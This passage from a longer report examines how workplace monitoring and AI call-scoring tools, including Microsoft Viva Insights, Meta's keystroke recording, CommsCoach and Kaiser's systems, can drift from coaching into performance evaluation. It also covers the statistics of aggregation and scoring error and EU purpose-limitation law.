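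The records behind the report are less private, because the employee's meetings and emails are stored in the company's calendar and email accounts. A manager who wants to know how much time she spends in meetings can add up the hours. Doing this by hand for 30 people over a year would take days, which offers some protection, but the employer can buy other software that does it in seconds.

A manager can also ask an employee to bring the report to her appraisal. She could refuse, but that would be awkward if her colleagues had already shown him theirs. An employer that wants the report to be used only for development therefore has to forbid managers from asking for it.

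Workers now also ask AI assistants for help. Someone who asks Microsoft's Copilot to explain a basic spreadsheet formula reveals a gap in her knowledge, as she might to a coach. But according to *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026), Microsoft's compliance software logs every Copilot interaction, and copies of the prompts and answers go into a hidden folder in the worker's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them.

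Illingworth wrote at the end of September that there was not yet a documented case of an employer disciplining someone for what they typed into a workplace AI tool. But employers have searched ordinary chat messages for evidence. After one report of misuse at its Dundee contact centre, the telecommunications company BT went through three months of Teams messages and dismissed two workers, who both won unfair dismissal claims. The case is not a documented example of drift, because there is no evidence that BT had promised not to use the messages this way.

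Employers can also read workers' questions to help them. People Managing People describes an AI tool at the software company Campminder that answers employees' questions about their career progression. The personnel team can see the questions and looks for subjects on which people need more guidance. The team could do most of this without names, but it would need a name to find and help an employee who keeps asking the same thing. She might welcome the help, or she might have used the software to avoid asking a person.

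### Productivity Score and the removal of names

Microsoft's Productivity Score measured how much an organisation used the features of its office software. Microsoft (2020) presented it as a way for IT administrators to help people work better, citing research that found sharing files online instead of emailing attachments could save up to 100 minutes a week. During a preview, the company added a feature that showed individual users' names and activity over 28 days.

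According to ITPro's *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash*, Wolfie Christl, who later wrote the Cracked Labs study of call centres, pointed out that employers could see the number of days on which a named employee had sent emails, used chat or mentioned colleagues in messages. Such counts are a poor measure of work, because a worker who settles a problem in one phone call may look less active than a colleague who sends 12 messages about it.

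After about a week of criticism, Microsoft removed the names on 1 December 2020. It said it would report communication, meetings, teamwork and similar measures only for the whole organisation. *Microsoft Steps Back from the Productivity Score Cliff* (2020) quotes Jared Spataro, the executive responsible, as saying that the product "was never designed to score individual users". This may be true, since the score belonged to the organisation, but an employer could have ranked its staff by their activity without individual scores.

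There is no evidence that any employer used the preview to evaluate workers, so Productivity Score is a documented risk rather than a case of drift. Microsoft removed the risk by taking names out of the product, so a customer's administrator could not restore them there. SWOOP Analytics' *SWOOP approach to privacy protection and anonymisation* describes a weaker arrangement in a rival product. Most of its dashboards do not show names, and customers can disable those that do, but they can presumably turn them back on.

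Microsoft's promise covered only what people could find out by using Productivity Score, not the activity records that the office programs still kept. My TechDecisions reported that the technical measures, such as whether programs were crashing, had never included user names but did identify devices. An IT department needs to know which laptop to repair, and it usually knows who has that laptop, so removing a name from a report does not always prevent someone from identifying the user.

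### How a group average can reveal one person

Viva Insights also gives managers and senior leaders figures on groups. The employer's administrator sets the minimum group size, which must be at least five people, according to Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings*. The Copilot Dashboard, which reports how much staff use the AI assistant, has a default minimum of ten, but administrators can lower it to five, according to Microsoft's *What’s new in Viva Insights*.

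The right threshold depends partly on who sees the report. In a reply on Microsoft's forum, Jake_Caddes explained that leaders' reports had a minimum of five because the employer had to assign leaders a special role before they could see them. Managers' reports had a minimum of ten because managers were looking at people who worked under them. The higher minimum makes sense because a manager who knows that one of her staff was on holiday last week can learn more from a change in the average than a stranger can.

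A minimum group size does not prevent someone from working out one person's hours by subtraction. Suppose five people work an average of 40 hours a week, or 200 hours in total. If one leaves the group and the other four average 38 hours, their total is 152, so the fifth person must have worked 48 hours.

A threshold of five would hide the second average, because only four people remain, but the same method works on larger groups. If six people average 39 hours and five of them average 37.2, their totals are 234 and 186, so the sixth person again worked 48 hours. With a threshold of ten, a manager would need the averages for eleven people and for ten of them.

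The subtraction is exact only if the other people's hours are the same in both averages, which is unlikely if the manager compares March with April. But if only one person has joined the team since January, and the manager can view the same week's average with and without people who joined since then, the other people's hours will be the same in both.

Rounding helps hide an individual's hours, especially in large groups. If the software rounds each average to the nearest hour, each can be off by up to half an hour. The totals for six and five people can then be off by up to 3 and 2.5 hours, so the manager can work out the sixth person's hours only to within 5.5 hours. For groups of 51 and 50, the possible error is 50.5 hours, which makes the calculation nearly useless.

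Software can also hide the scores of some groups that meet the threshold. Suppose a department of 20 has teams of nine, eight and three people, and the threshold is five. If the software hid only the smallest team's score, anyone could calculate it from the scores for the department and the other two teams. Viva Glint, Microsoft's staff survey product, therefore also hides the next smallest group's score, according to Microsoft's *Viva Glint Ask the Experts series* (2024). A manager could then work out only a combined score for the 11 people in the two hidden teams.

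But no threshold helps when everyone in the group has the same figure. If the Copilot Dashboard shows that a team of ten did not use Copilot at all last month, their manager knows that each of them did not use it.

A stronger method, differential privacy, adds random noise to the results so that changing one person's data can alter the probability of any particular result by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>. Here *e* is about 2.72, and the system's designer chooses ε (epsilon). A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

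For example, if each person's weekly hours must lie between 0 and 60, changing one person's figure can move the average of *n* people by at most 60/*n*. A standard version of the method adds noise with an average size of 60/(*n*ε). With ε set at 1, the average would typically be wrong by 12 hours for five people and by 0.6 hours for 100 people. The method works well for a large department but gives little useful information about a small team.

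Microsoft promises on its privacy page that individuals "can never be identified" from the figures shown to managers and leaders, because the figures are protected by differential privacy. That promise is stronger than what differential privacy guarantees, which is a limit on how much someone can learn about an individual. The limit depends on the privacy parameter ε and weakens as the system releases more results about the same people.

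Some employers may also want more than averages. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at the survey company Qualtrics, distinguishes "listening", which is open and aggregated, from monitoring, which can lead to punishment. He also recommends combining surveys, written comments and data on behaviour to predict who will perform well or leave. An employer can use group figures to forecast how many people will leave, but it needs data on individuals to predict who they will be.

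### What remains under the reports

Viva Insights starts with 13 months of data and adds more until it holds 27 months, according to Microsoft's *Advanced insights FAQ*. A customer can ask to provide less, with a minimum of one month. A long history helps with planning, as at Royal Mail, but it also gives more chances to work out one person's data by subtracting one group figure from another, because more people will have joined and left each team.

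Analysts who use the advanced version get aggregated and "de-identified" figures, which omit names. This may not be enough to hide someone in an unusual job. If the data include each person's role and office, an analyst can identify the only payroll manager in Leeds.

Employers can also limit who sees the reports. SWOOP Analytics, for example, lets them restrict its analytics to a small group of named users, but an administrator who controls that group can later add a manager to it.

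| Safeguard | Who can change it | Named records that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Personal report | Microsoft; the employer's administrator can switch it off | Emails, meetings and chats in company accounts |
| Aggregation threshold | The administrator, but not below five in Viva Insights | The records behind each average |
| Removal of names | Microsoft in Productivity Score; the customer in SWOOP | Activity records elsewhere in the office software |
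| Shorter retention | The customer, on request, down to one month in Viva Insights | The original emails and calendar entries, until the employer deletes them |
| Access controls | The administrator | All of them |

The employer can weaken or get round most of these protections without asking its staff, except for the removal of names from Productivity Score. The protections still help, because the employer has to change a setting or look for the information elsewhere, and a worker or union may notice. A union could strengthen them by insisting that the threshold can't be changed without its agreement, as pilots' unions do for changes to flight data programmes.

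Keeping less data also protects workers when data leaks. People Managing People describes WorkComposer, a monitoring tool that takes periodic screenshots and has more than 200,000 users. In February 2025, researchers found more than 21 million of its screenshots in online storage that anyone could open. They told the company the next day, but it did not close the storage until April. Banning managers from using the screenshots in appraisals would not have protected workers whose passwords appeared in them.

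### What a vendor's warning requires of a customer

Microsoft's Dynamics 365 Field Service helps dispatchers manage workers such as repair technicians, cleaners and home carers. A report by Christl for Cracked Labs, described in 404 Media's *How a Microsoft App is Powering Employee Surveillance*, examined how the software predicts the length of a job. In one of Microsoft's examples, a manager has set aside seven and a half hours, but the software predicts eight hours and 50 minutes, partly because assigning the job to an imaginary worker, Bob Kozak, adds about 13 minutes. On another job, choosing Eva Dawson lowers the predicted time by about 51 minutes.

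A dispatcher can use this prediction to avoid promising a customer an impossible time. A manager might also conclude from it that Bob is slow. But like the telephone figures for Susannah and Bill in the 1980s, it does not show whether he works slowly or usually gets the difficult repairs. The software also has performance reports on late jobs, travel time, idle time and customer satisfaction, and managers can apparently filter them by worker.

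Microsoft has said that the technology is for improving a team's performance and that customers should not use it to make decisions affecting anyone's employment. It also told 404 Media that Field Service was not a surveillance tool, and that customers were "solely responsible" for using it lawfully.

The warning appeared in a blog post, which by itself would not normally become part of a customer's contract. Even if Microsoft put the same words into the contract, the agreement would be between Microsoft and the employer, so a technician dismissed for idle time might have no right to enforce it. Microsoft would have to find out what the employer had done and decide whether to act against a paying customer.

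The warning could still help her in a dispute. If her employer told a tribunal that the figures proved she was lazy, her lawyer could reply that the software's maker had advised against using them this way. The warning may also persuade a careful personnel department to look for better evidence. But a vendor that wants to prevent this use can do more by leaving out individual reports, as Microsoft did when it removed names from Productivity Score.

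The performance reports in Microsoft's scheduling software were available throughout Europe except in Germany. Christl suspected this was because Germany strongly protects workers' data. Microsoft can therefore sell the software without the reports, although managers elsewhere may consider them a good reason to buy it.

### JPMorgan's comparison of working hours

JPMorgan's pilot of monitoring software is unusual because the bank suspects junior bankers of reporting too few hours. In 2024 it limited them to 80 hours a week, with exceptions for work such as live deals. The bank told FStech that the software was meant to stop people from under-reporting their hours to avoid having to rest (*JPMorgan piloting monitoring software for junior bankers’ working hours*).

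Suppose a banker's time sheet shows 78 hours, but software estimates 91 from her video calls, keystrokes and meetings. She may have worked 13 hours without reporting them, or the software may have counted time she didn't work, such as the rest of a two-hour meeting that ended after 20 minutes. The software could also undercount her hours by missing an evening she spent reading a printed contract.

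People Managing People argues that the report gives a banker little she can act on, because deals and senior bankers determine how long she works. A manager who learns that he asks too many closed-ended questions can ask fewer the next day, but a first-year analyst usually cannot decide to go home. The easiest number for her to change is the one on her time sheet. If she makes it more accurate, the bank gets what it wanted. If her boss still expects 91 hours of work and an 80-hour time sheet, she may look for ways to work that leave no record.

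Burleigh describes similar pressure at Bank of America, where a Wall Street Journal investigation in 2024 found that superiors routinely told junior bankers to lie about their hours. Comparing time sheets with computer records could help a banker told to lie by giving her evidence that the false hours were not her own idea.

To protect her, though, JPMorgan may have to do more than make her aware of the figures. The 80-hour limit does not help her if the bank sees that she is working 91 hours and does nothing. But stepping in means acting on a record that also suggests her time sheet was wrong. The bank could resolve this by promising not to discipline junior bankers over past discrepancies and by questioning the senior bankers whose teams have the largest ones.

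No evidence has emerged that JPMorgan has used the tool to evaluate employees. Its promise not to do so would be more reliable if the bank deleted the reports after a few weeks and kept them from anyone who sets bonuses.

### Meta's recordings for training AI

In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work programs. The software, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), would also take occasional screenshots. Meta wanted to teach its AI models how people use computers, for instance how they choose from a drop-down menu.

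Meta's purpose was to train AI models, not to coach or evaluate workers, but it made the kind of promise that employers make about coaching tools. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that Meta would not use the data for performance assessments or anything else except training models, according to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). At the time, Meta was also planning to lay off a tenth of its workforce from 20 May.

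Meta employees could not opt out of the recording at first. Some worried that the software would capture passwords or immigration documents, and others worried that they were training their replacements. By early June, more than 1,500 had signed a petition against it. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. An employee who forgets to pause the recording before typing a password may still have it recorded.

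Meta paused the whole programme on 22 June, after the petition. The immediate reason was that everyone at the company had been able to access sensitive employee data, including private conversations and performance data, according to Stan's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Meta said it had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly, according to Bianews' *Meta暂停监控训练员工键盘鼠标行为* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian article.

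The exposure undermined the promise even if nobody looked at the data. A manager choosing whom to lay off could apparently have opened it as easily as an engineer training a model. Software that takes screenshots may also capture an appraisal while a manager is writing it, so a tool not meant for evaluation can end up storing evaluations.

By September more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition, and the programme was still suspended. Meta said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned, but had not explained how it had used the data already collected or whether it had trained models on them, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

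In July, 26 employees selected for the layoffs sued Meta. They allege that Meta used several internal AI systems to score and rank people based on their keystrokes, screen content, browser history, messages and how much they used AI tools. All 26 had taken protected leave, such as parental or medical leave, and they claim that many of the scores could not rise while they were away (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*).

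If two people each earn 60 activity points per month worked, but one spends half the year on parental leave, their yearly totals are 720 and 360. A ranking by yearly total would put the parent far below the colleague, although both worked at the same pace. Dividing each total by the months worked would remove the difference.

Meta denies the claims. One of its personnel directors said in a sworn statement that business leaders had made the selections, using criteria such as past performance ratings, length of service, location and skills, and that AI had made none of the decisions. But people can make the final choice using ratings that software has influenced, so the statement does not by itself settle what information the leaders had. The employees also object to AI-assisted performance reviews.

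Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs while the claims went to arbitration. According to Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, he thought the case raised "serious questions" but that the employees had not shown they were likely to win. The two sides' sworn statements conflicted sharply, and neither the employees' lawyers nor the court had yet been able to check Meta's account against its internal records.

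The lawsuit has therefore not established that Meta used keystrokes to choose whom to lay off, or that any such data came from MCI. The timing gives some reason to doubt that MCI was important. Meta announced MCI to staff only about four weeks before the layoffs were due to start, so for most people it could have recorded only a small part of their year. Records of who opened the MCI data and what the people choosing the layoffs saw would be much better evidence than the company's promise or the employees' suspicions.

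## AI scoring of every call, 2019 to 2026

Call centres used to store far more recordings than anyone had time to hear. Automated scoring software now transcribes calls and marks them against set criteria, usually covering every call instead of a sample. Some versions also advise workers during the call.

### Live prompts at MetLife

In 2019 the insurance company MetLife was using an AI program called Cogito with 1,500 of its call-centre workers. The NZ Herald described how it worked for Conor Sprouls, who answered calls in Warwick, Rhode Island. A small blue box in the corner of his screen showed a speedometer if he talked too fast and a coffee cup if he sounded sleepy. An "empathy" prompt was a cue to match the customer's mood.

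After every call, Cogito also added the number of prompts he had received to a dashboard that his supervisor could open. If he minimised the box, Cogito notified the supervisor. Joshua Feast, Cogito's chief executive, said the goal was to make workers more effective by giving them real-time feedback. The prompts could do this without anyone counting them, as could the spoken warnings in Royal Mail's vans.

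The totals could help a supervisor find people who need training, but they would be a poor basis for an appraisal. Suppose one worker gets 30 prompts in 60 calls and another gets 20 in 25. The first has the higher total, but the second gets more prompts per call (0.8 compared with 0.5). Even the rate may reflect the software's faults as well as the worker's. Some MetLife employees, for example, struggled to work out how to make the empathy prompt stop.

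MetLife said that the program had raised customer satisfaction by 13 per cent. The employees at Warwick seemed to find it a mild annoyance at worst, and several liked the prompts. Some of the rise in satisfaction may have come from workers knowing that a supervisor could see their totals. No evidence shows that MetLife promised to keep the totals out of appraisals or that it used them in one, so this is not a documented case of a feedback tool becoming an evaluation tool.

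### How software marks a call

Newer systems score what workers say as well as how they say it. One of them is CommsCoach, which the American company GovWorx makes for emergency call centres. According to the *Privacy Evaluation Report Card* published by the City of Long Beach, California, the software evaluates every 911 call, using the audio and the notes that the call-taker typed into the dispatch system.

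Speech recognition first turns the audio into text. A language model from OpenAI then answers yes-or-no questions about the call, such as whether the call-taker asked a required follow-up question. If ten questions apply and eight of the answers are yes, the call might score 80 per cent. The software can also compare the conversation with the call-taker's notes, which should catch someone who heard "15 Oak Street" and typed "50". But if the speech recognition transcribes "15" as "50", a call-taker who typed the right address may lose a mark.

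A yes-or-no question can require judgement, although the city describes the criteria as objective because each question has only two possible answers. Hoodline (2026) reports that the checks also cover tone and professionalism. Two supervisors could easily disagree about whether a call-taker who interrupted a screaming caller was professional.

Supervisors can override the software's answers. GovWorx uses their corrections to refine its instructions to the model, and a customer can let overrides change the criteria automatically. This should reduce repeated mistakes, but it makes scores from different months harder to compare. A call-taker whose score rises from 78 in March to 84 in October may have improved, or the scoring may have changed. An employer could check by having the software rescore the same old calls after each change.

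Many systems also use sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a speaker's mood is positive or negative. It can draw on the words in the transcript, the pitch and pace of the voice, or both. (The European Union bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices, with narrow exceptions.) A customer's mood depends heavily on why he called. Someone who learns that the company has refused his claim may be angry however well the worker explains it. If one team handles refused claims and another sells new policies, their average sentiment scores will mostly reflect that difference.

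GovWorx now sells live prompts too. Its program monitors an emergency call, shows the call-taker which questions to ask and alerts a supervisor when necessary. In a GovWorx press release, Paul Jokerst, an administrator at the police department in O'Fallon, Missouri, says the department's call-taking compliance rose from single digits to 96 per cent. The department had combined the prompts with guide cards and complete quality checks, so the prompts may not account for the whole rise. The figure measures whether call-takers followed the procedure and doesn't show whether help arrived sooner.

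### Five calls or 400

A supervisor who marks calls by hand might check five of a worker's calls each month. Suppose the worker passes 80 per cent of checks in the long run and each call contains one check. Her score on any sample will usually differ from 80 by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this difference, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of checks she passes in the long run and *n* is the number of calls in the sample. For five calls it is √(0.8 × 0.2/5), or about 18 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 400 calls.

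She could therefore score 60 per cent one month and 100 per cent the next without any change in her work. If the software marks 400 calls, her score will usually fall between 76 and 84 per cent.

Now suppose that a colleague passes 85 per cent of checks. The table shows how likely he is to get the higher score.

| Calls marked for each worker | Standard error of her score | Chance that the better worker scores higher |
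|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 points | 41% |
| 20 | 9 points | 58% |
| 100 | 4 points | 80% |
| 400 | 2 points | 97% |

With five calls each, he also has a 26 per cent chance of scoring lower than she does, and otherwise they tie. A manager who ranked them on these scores would be relying largely on luck, and a union could easily point this out. With 400 calls each, the union could no longer make that argument, and the coaching file would appear to support a ranking.

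Real score sheets contain many checks per call, but the extra checks reduce the standard error less than unrelated checks would, because results from the same call are often related. A worker flustered by an angry customer may fail six checks in a row. If a supervisor makes 50 checks on each of five calls, the standard error will be between the 2.5 points that 250 unrelated checks would give and the 18 points that five would give.

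### Errors that more calls do not remove

The formula covers only chance variation. Suppose a third worker also passes 80 per cent of her checks, but the software has trouble with her accent and wrongly marks one in ten of those passes as failures. Her score will settle at about 72 per cent. With five calls, the eight-point gap would be hard to distinguish from bad luck. With 400 calls, the standard error of the difference between her score and that of the worker with 80 per cent is only about 3 points. A manager would be right to conclude that the scores really differ, but would be wrong to attribute the gap to her performance. Scoring more calls would make him more confident in this mistake, because it would reduce the chance variation but not the software's error.

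Errors that affect everyone equally distort a ranking less, but they can still push someone below a pass mark. If the software gets a random 5 per cent of all checks wrong, a worker who deserves 80 per cent will average 77, and her colleague who deserves 85 will average 81.5. They stay in the right order, but the first worker now falls below a pass mark of 80.

Even a low error rate produces many wrong marks when the software checks every call. A system that makes 50 checks per call and gets 2 per cent of them wrong will make one mistake per call on average. A worker who takes 20 calls a day will get about 20 wrong marks, some of them in her favour, and would have to go through 1,000 checks to find them.

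An employer can test the software by having people mark the same calls, but much of the agreement may be due to chance. Suppose a supervisor and the software each pass 90 per cent of checks, and they agree on 91 per cent. If both had passed checks at random at that rate, they would still have agreed 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. Here it is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The employer should also check the error rate for each accent group, because a good average can hide poor results for a small group.

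In interviews for Pannini and Benassi's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (2026), many union representatives suggested that sentiment analysis might be sensitive to accents and might put neurodivergent workers at a disadvantage. They had reason to want the software tested, but the evidence of accent errors in British call centres consists of suspicions, with no measurements of how often such errors occur.

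Long Beach acknowledges that OpenAI's models can be biased and trains its staff to recognise bias. The software sends flagged calls to a supervisor, who may notice if it fails someone unfairly. But the supervisor is less likely to see calls it passes by mistake, or small unfair deductions on calls it doesn't flag. If those deductions mostly affect one group of workers, they will lower that group's average scores.

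### Sentiment scores and pay in British call centres

Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives across eight call centres. They found that 81.3 per cent of workers in telecommunications and finance had their voices constantly recorded, typically with sentiment analysis. This figure covers all workers recorded in this way, whether or not their pay depends on the results.

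The evidence about pay comes from the interviews, in which union representatives said that measures related to sentiment could affect variable pay by up to 40 per cent. For a worker who has a salary of £24,000 and can earn another £3,000 in variable pay, £1,200 a year could depend on these measures. The representatives' accounts are good evidence that some employers use the scores in setting pay, but we would need pay records to know how much workers typically lose.

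These call centres are not clear cases of drift. Employers already assessed workers on samples of calls before the software arrived, and they presented it as a more consistent and objective way to assess performance, as well as a way to identify training needs.

Some workers reported that their scores had dropped without explanation after their employers introduced the software. The new scores may still have been accurate. Jawahar and Williams found that supervisors tend to mark more generously when pay is at stake, and software does not raise scores to avoid an awkward conversation. But workers could not check how they had been scored. Managers and suppliers typically told them that the software analysed only the technical content of a conversation, which many union representatives doubted. Workers who did not know whether they had lost marks for their answers or their tone could not know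 which to change.

In some of the call centres, workers could ask a manager to review a call with a negative score, while in others this was difficult. Workers seemed to feel less negative about the software where they could more easily challenge scores and have a manager correct them. An employer that allows corrections may also treat staff better in other ways, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference. Still, a worker can test this protection by disputing a score.

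Corrections take time, however. Suppose the software gives a negative score to 5 per cent of a worker's 400 monthly calls. That makes 20 calls, or 300 for a team of 15. At six minutes per call, a manager would need 30 hours a month to review them all. Pannini and Benassi also report that many managers had a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked. Such a manager can correct a plainly wrong mark, but may not notice that the software makes the same mistake on everyone's calls.

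Many employers consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt the software. By then the representatives had little influence over how it would affect pay or discipline.

### Co-op Legal Services

Co-op Legal Services, part of the British retail and funerals group, advises people about wills, probate and estates. In October 2026 The Guardian reported a whistleblower's complaint that the firm's use of AI to monitor calls was "oppressive and dystopian". Rose (2026) reports in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* that the system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives pass and fail scores to managers, who use the data to analyse employees' performance.

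Co-op Legal Services said that reviewing every conversation helped it keep standards high and meet its regulator's requirements, while allowing "more informed support, coaching and development for colleagues". It also said that the tool did not make decisions, according to bdnews24.com's *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026). The company has good reason to check calls rather than wait for complaints, because a client who gets bad advice about probate may lose money and not discover the mistake for months.

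The Guardian's account and the company's could both be true, since a manager can study a worker's scores to coach her. But there is no sign of anything like the airlines' gatekeeper to keep the scores out of her appraisal. The reports show that managers receive scores and use them to analyse performance, but not that anyone has lost pay or received a warning because of one, or that the company had promised to use the scores only for coaching. One worker called the monitoring "the thin end of the wedge", fearing what the company might do next.

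The company had received no formal grievances about the system, and a recent staff survey contained no negative references to it. This is only modest reassurance, because the system was about two months old and the workers who objected spoke to a newspaper anonymously.

The Guardian also reported that the company used the data partly to increase sales. This could affect the advice as well as the worker. Suppose 5 of 50 checks concern offering the client another service. A worker who decides not to sell anything to a recently widowed caller in tears could do everything else perfectly and still score only 90 per cent. A coach could agree with that decision, but a manager who saw only the percentage would not know the worker had made it.

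### Kaiser's advice nurses

Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare group, employs nurses to advise patients by telephone. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), seven current and former nurses said managers routinely criticised them for spending more than 15 minutes on a call or summoned them to performance meetings. They said call time also counted towards their monthly scores.

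Kaiser replied that it did not use average handle time to assess performance or enforce limits on call time. It said people reviewed and oversaw any tools it used in its contact centres. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since a manager can question a nurse about one long call without using her average. But that would not explain why the nurses said call time affected their monthly scores.

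Several of the nurses had attended the meetings as union representatives. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez said managers had found that colleagues' only fault was staying on the line too long. Pa Vue had seen nurses get lower scores for following their professional opinion instead of the software's recommendations. Her own score had fallen after she repeated advice to a patient who she feared had a heart problem. These accounts are stronger evidence that the software was used to evaluate nurses than a general complaint about surveillance would be, although they come from one side shortly before contract talks.

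Sanchez once stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police arrived, knowing the call would affect her average for weeks. The effect on a monthly average might be small. If a nurse takes 400 calls a month that average 12 minutes, replacing one with a 70-minute call adds about nine seconds to the average. But a manager who questions every call over 15 minutes will notice the long one even if the nurse's other calls were short. Calls with an interpreter often take 30 minutes or more, so a nurse who handles many of them could face such questions every week.

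Kaiser also tested an AI tool that rated the empathy and tone of nurses and patients. The test ran from summer to November 2024 and ended after nurses petitioned for more transparency and respect for their professional judgement. Managers told union representatives that they might bring the tool back. One nurse said it "would grade us wrong all the time", but there is no independent measure of its accuracy. There is also no evidence that its ratings affected anyone's appraisal.

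Sanchez had not seen Kaiser dismiss a nurse for long calls, but fear of a low score may still have affected patients. Another nurse described a call from an elderly woman who needed someone to talk to, having just learned that she had terminal cancer. The nurse wanted to comfort her but held back, worried about her monthly score and a possible reprimand. The state regulator had no patient complaints about the length of Kaiser's calls when journalists requested its records in 2024, but a patient like this woman would probably not have known why the nurse was brief.

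### Burger King's headset assistant

In February 2026 Burger King announced Patty, an AI assistant connected to the headsets of its American restaurant staff. According to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), it can detect phrases such as "please", "thank you" and "welcome". The company was testing the headset in 500 restaurants and planned to release it more widely in the United States by the end of the year.

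Burger King said the aim was to help managers understand patterns in service and coach their staff, not to score employees for using particular phrases. Detecting phrases is simpler than having a language model judge a conversation, and the result is easier to check, but it is a crude measure of politeness. A worker who says "thank you" to every customer in a bored voice could rank above one who jokes with a regular and never uses the phrase.

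Burger King would need only restaurant totals to find where staff rarely greet customers. Shift totals would be riskier because they could identify someone who was taking orders alone. There is no evidence that Burger King has used the counts to discipline or rank workers. If a franchise owner did so, it would be a much clearer case of drift than the Co-op's scores, because Burger King has said what it does not intend to do with the technology.

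### Emergency call-takers

Halton Regional Police, in Ontario, uses GovWorx technology to choose and train 911 call-takers. Talbot reported in *Halton police embrace AI in hiring, training 911 call takers* (2026) that 1,400 people had applied for a recent job and that the force used an AI aptitude test to help select candidates. The software also creates practice calls, with fire alarms or explosions in the background. According to CP24's *Halton Regional Police uses AI in hiring, training 911 call takers* (2026), the police said AI had halved the time they needed to evaluate candidates.

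Applicants know that the police use the aptitude test to decide whether to hire them. Brian Dodd, who manages the communications bureau, said that the force did not use AI in answering 911 calls "for any reason". A separate AI program handles some non-emergency calls. There is no evidence that Halton uses AI to score its current employees' emergency calls, although some of GovWorx's other customers do.

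Jannene reported that Milwaukee uses CommsCoach both to train and to evaluate its operators. Tony Bueno, who runs the city's emergency communications, called it an investment in "people, process and accountability". Macomb County, Michigan, approved a one-year, $41,000 contract to review and evaluate calls, with professional development as one of its goals, according to Government Technology's *AI Will Assist Macomb County, Mich., Dispatch on 911 Calls*. Neither place presented the software as only a coaching tool.

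Long Beach's written policy authorises the software for quality assurance, training, coaching and "workforce analytics", and prohibits using it for "unauthorized employee monitoring or unsubstantiated disciplinary purposes". The word "unsubstantiated" is open to wide interpretation. If the software marks a call-taker down for rudeness and a supervisor listens to the recording and agrees, the supervisor can argue that the charge is substantiated. A sole-basis clause would at least give a union grounds to ask for evidence other than the call. Hoodline reported that supervisors would still issue the final performance evaluations and would use flagged recordings in coaching, so a supervisor may hear a worker's mistake while coaching and later evaluate that worker.

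The City of Long Beach's system logs who has opened the records and keeps these logs for at least a year. The logs could help show whether a supervisor had looked through a call-taker's old scores just before disciplining her. But the city has senior staff of the same department review access, so a union would have to ask them for the evidence or get an arbitrator to order its release.

### Feedback that stays with the worker

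An employer could offer much of this coaching without sending anyone's scores to a manager. A live prompt needs to appear only on the worker's own screen. A teacher could use similar software on a recording of her own lesson to see what share of the time she talked, or how many of her questions invited more than a one-word answer. This would be similar to the analysis the Cognite manager used to improve his interviews. The report would be private only if the school could not open it or get a copy from the supplier.

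Teachers at Multiverse, a training company founded by Euan Blair, complained that blanket AI monitoring of online classes was "remorseless" and "unnerving", according to *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call*. They objected to the monitoring itself, and their complaints do not show that Multiverse had used private feedback in an appraisal.

Practice calls suit private feedback because no real caller is at risk. Long Beach's call-takers can run simulations whenever they want to improve, and the software can score them the same way as real calls. The city has withheld some details about access, so it is unclear whether supervisors can see the scores from voluntary practice. If they can, a call-taker who is bad at handling callers with chest pain has a reason to practise something she already does well instead. The city could remove that reason by showing the scores only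 to her and deleting them when she finishes. The airline agreement that covers flight simulators gives pilots similar protection.

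## Laws, court rulings and AI agreements on the reuse of monitoring records

A law can stop an employer from collecting a record, limit what the employer later does with it, or regulate the decision to discipline or dismiss someone. Courts in France and Hannover accepted continuous collection by Amazon, and most employers can also lawfully record calls or scans. A worker whose employer told her that her scores were for coaching must therefore rely mainly on laws that limit later use or regulate discipline and dismissal.

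### Purpose limitation and the compatibility test

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes purpose limitation a legal duty and requires employers to specify their purposes when they collect personal data.

The duty rules out only new purposes that are incompatible with the original one. Unless the worker consents or a law allows the new use, the employer has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the worker, and whether there are safeguards such as replacing names with codes.

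Suppose a call centre told staff that it scored calls only for coaching, but now wants to use the scores to decide whom to dismiss. The purposes are linked, since both concern the quality of calls, and the scores are not especially sensitive. But the employer had told workers to expect something else, and some of them would lose their jobs. A worker would have a strong argument that the new use was incompatible with the original purpose.

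Purpose limitation can hold an employer to a narrow purpose it has stated, but it does not require the employer to state a narrow one. The worker's argument would be much weaker if the employer had announced from the start that it scored calls for "training, quality and performance management". Using the scores to evaluate her would then not be a new purpose, and she would have to show that the original purpose was too vague or that the employer had collected too much data.

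### A refuse driver's log in Norway

Norway's Supreme Court applied an earlier version of this rule in *HR-2013-00234-A* (2013). The case concerned Avfallsservice, a waste company with about 25 employees. In 2009 it gave its drivers a device that showed them their route and the bins to empty. For each bin, the driver pressed "yes" if he had emptied it or entered the reason he had not. The office stored these reports but could not follow the lorry between bins. The company wanted the information to plan routes and work out how long they should take.

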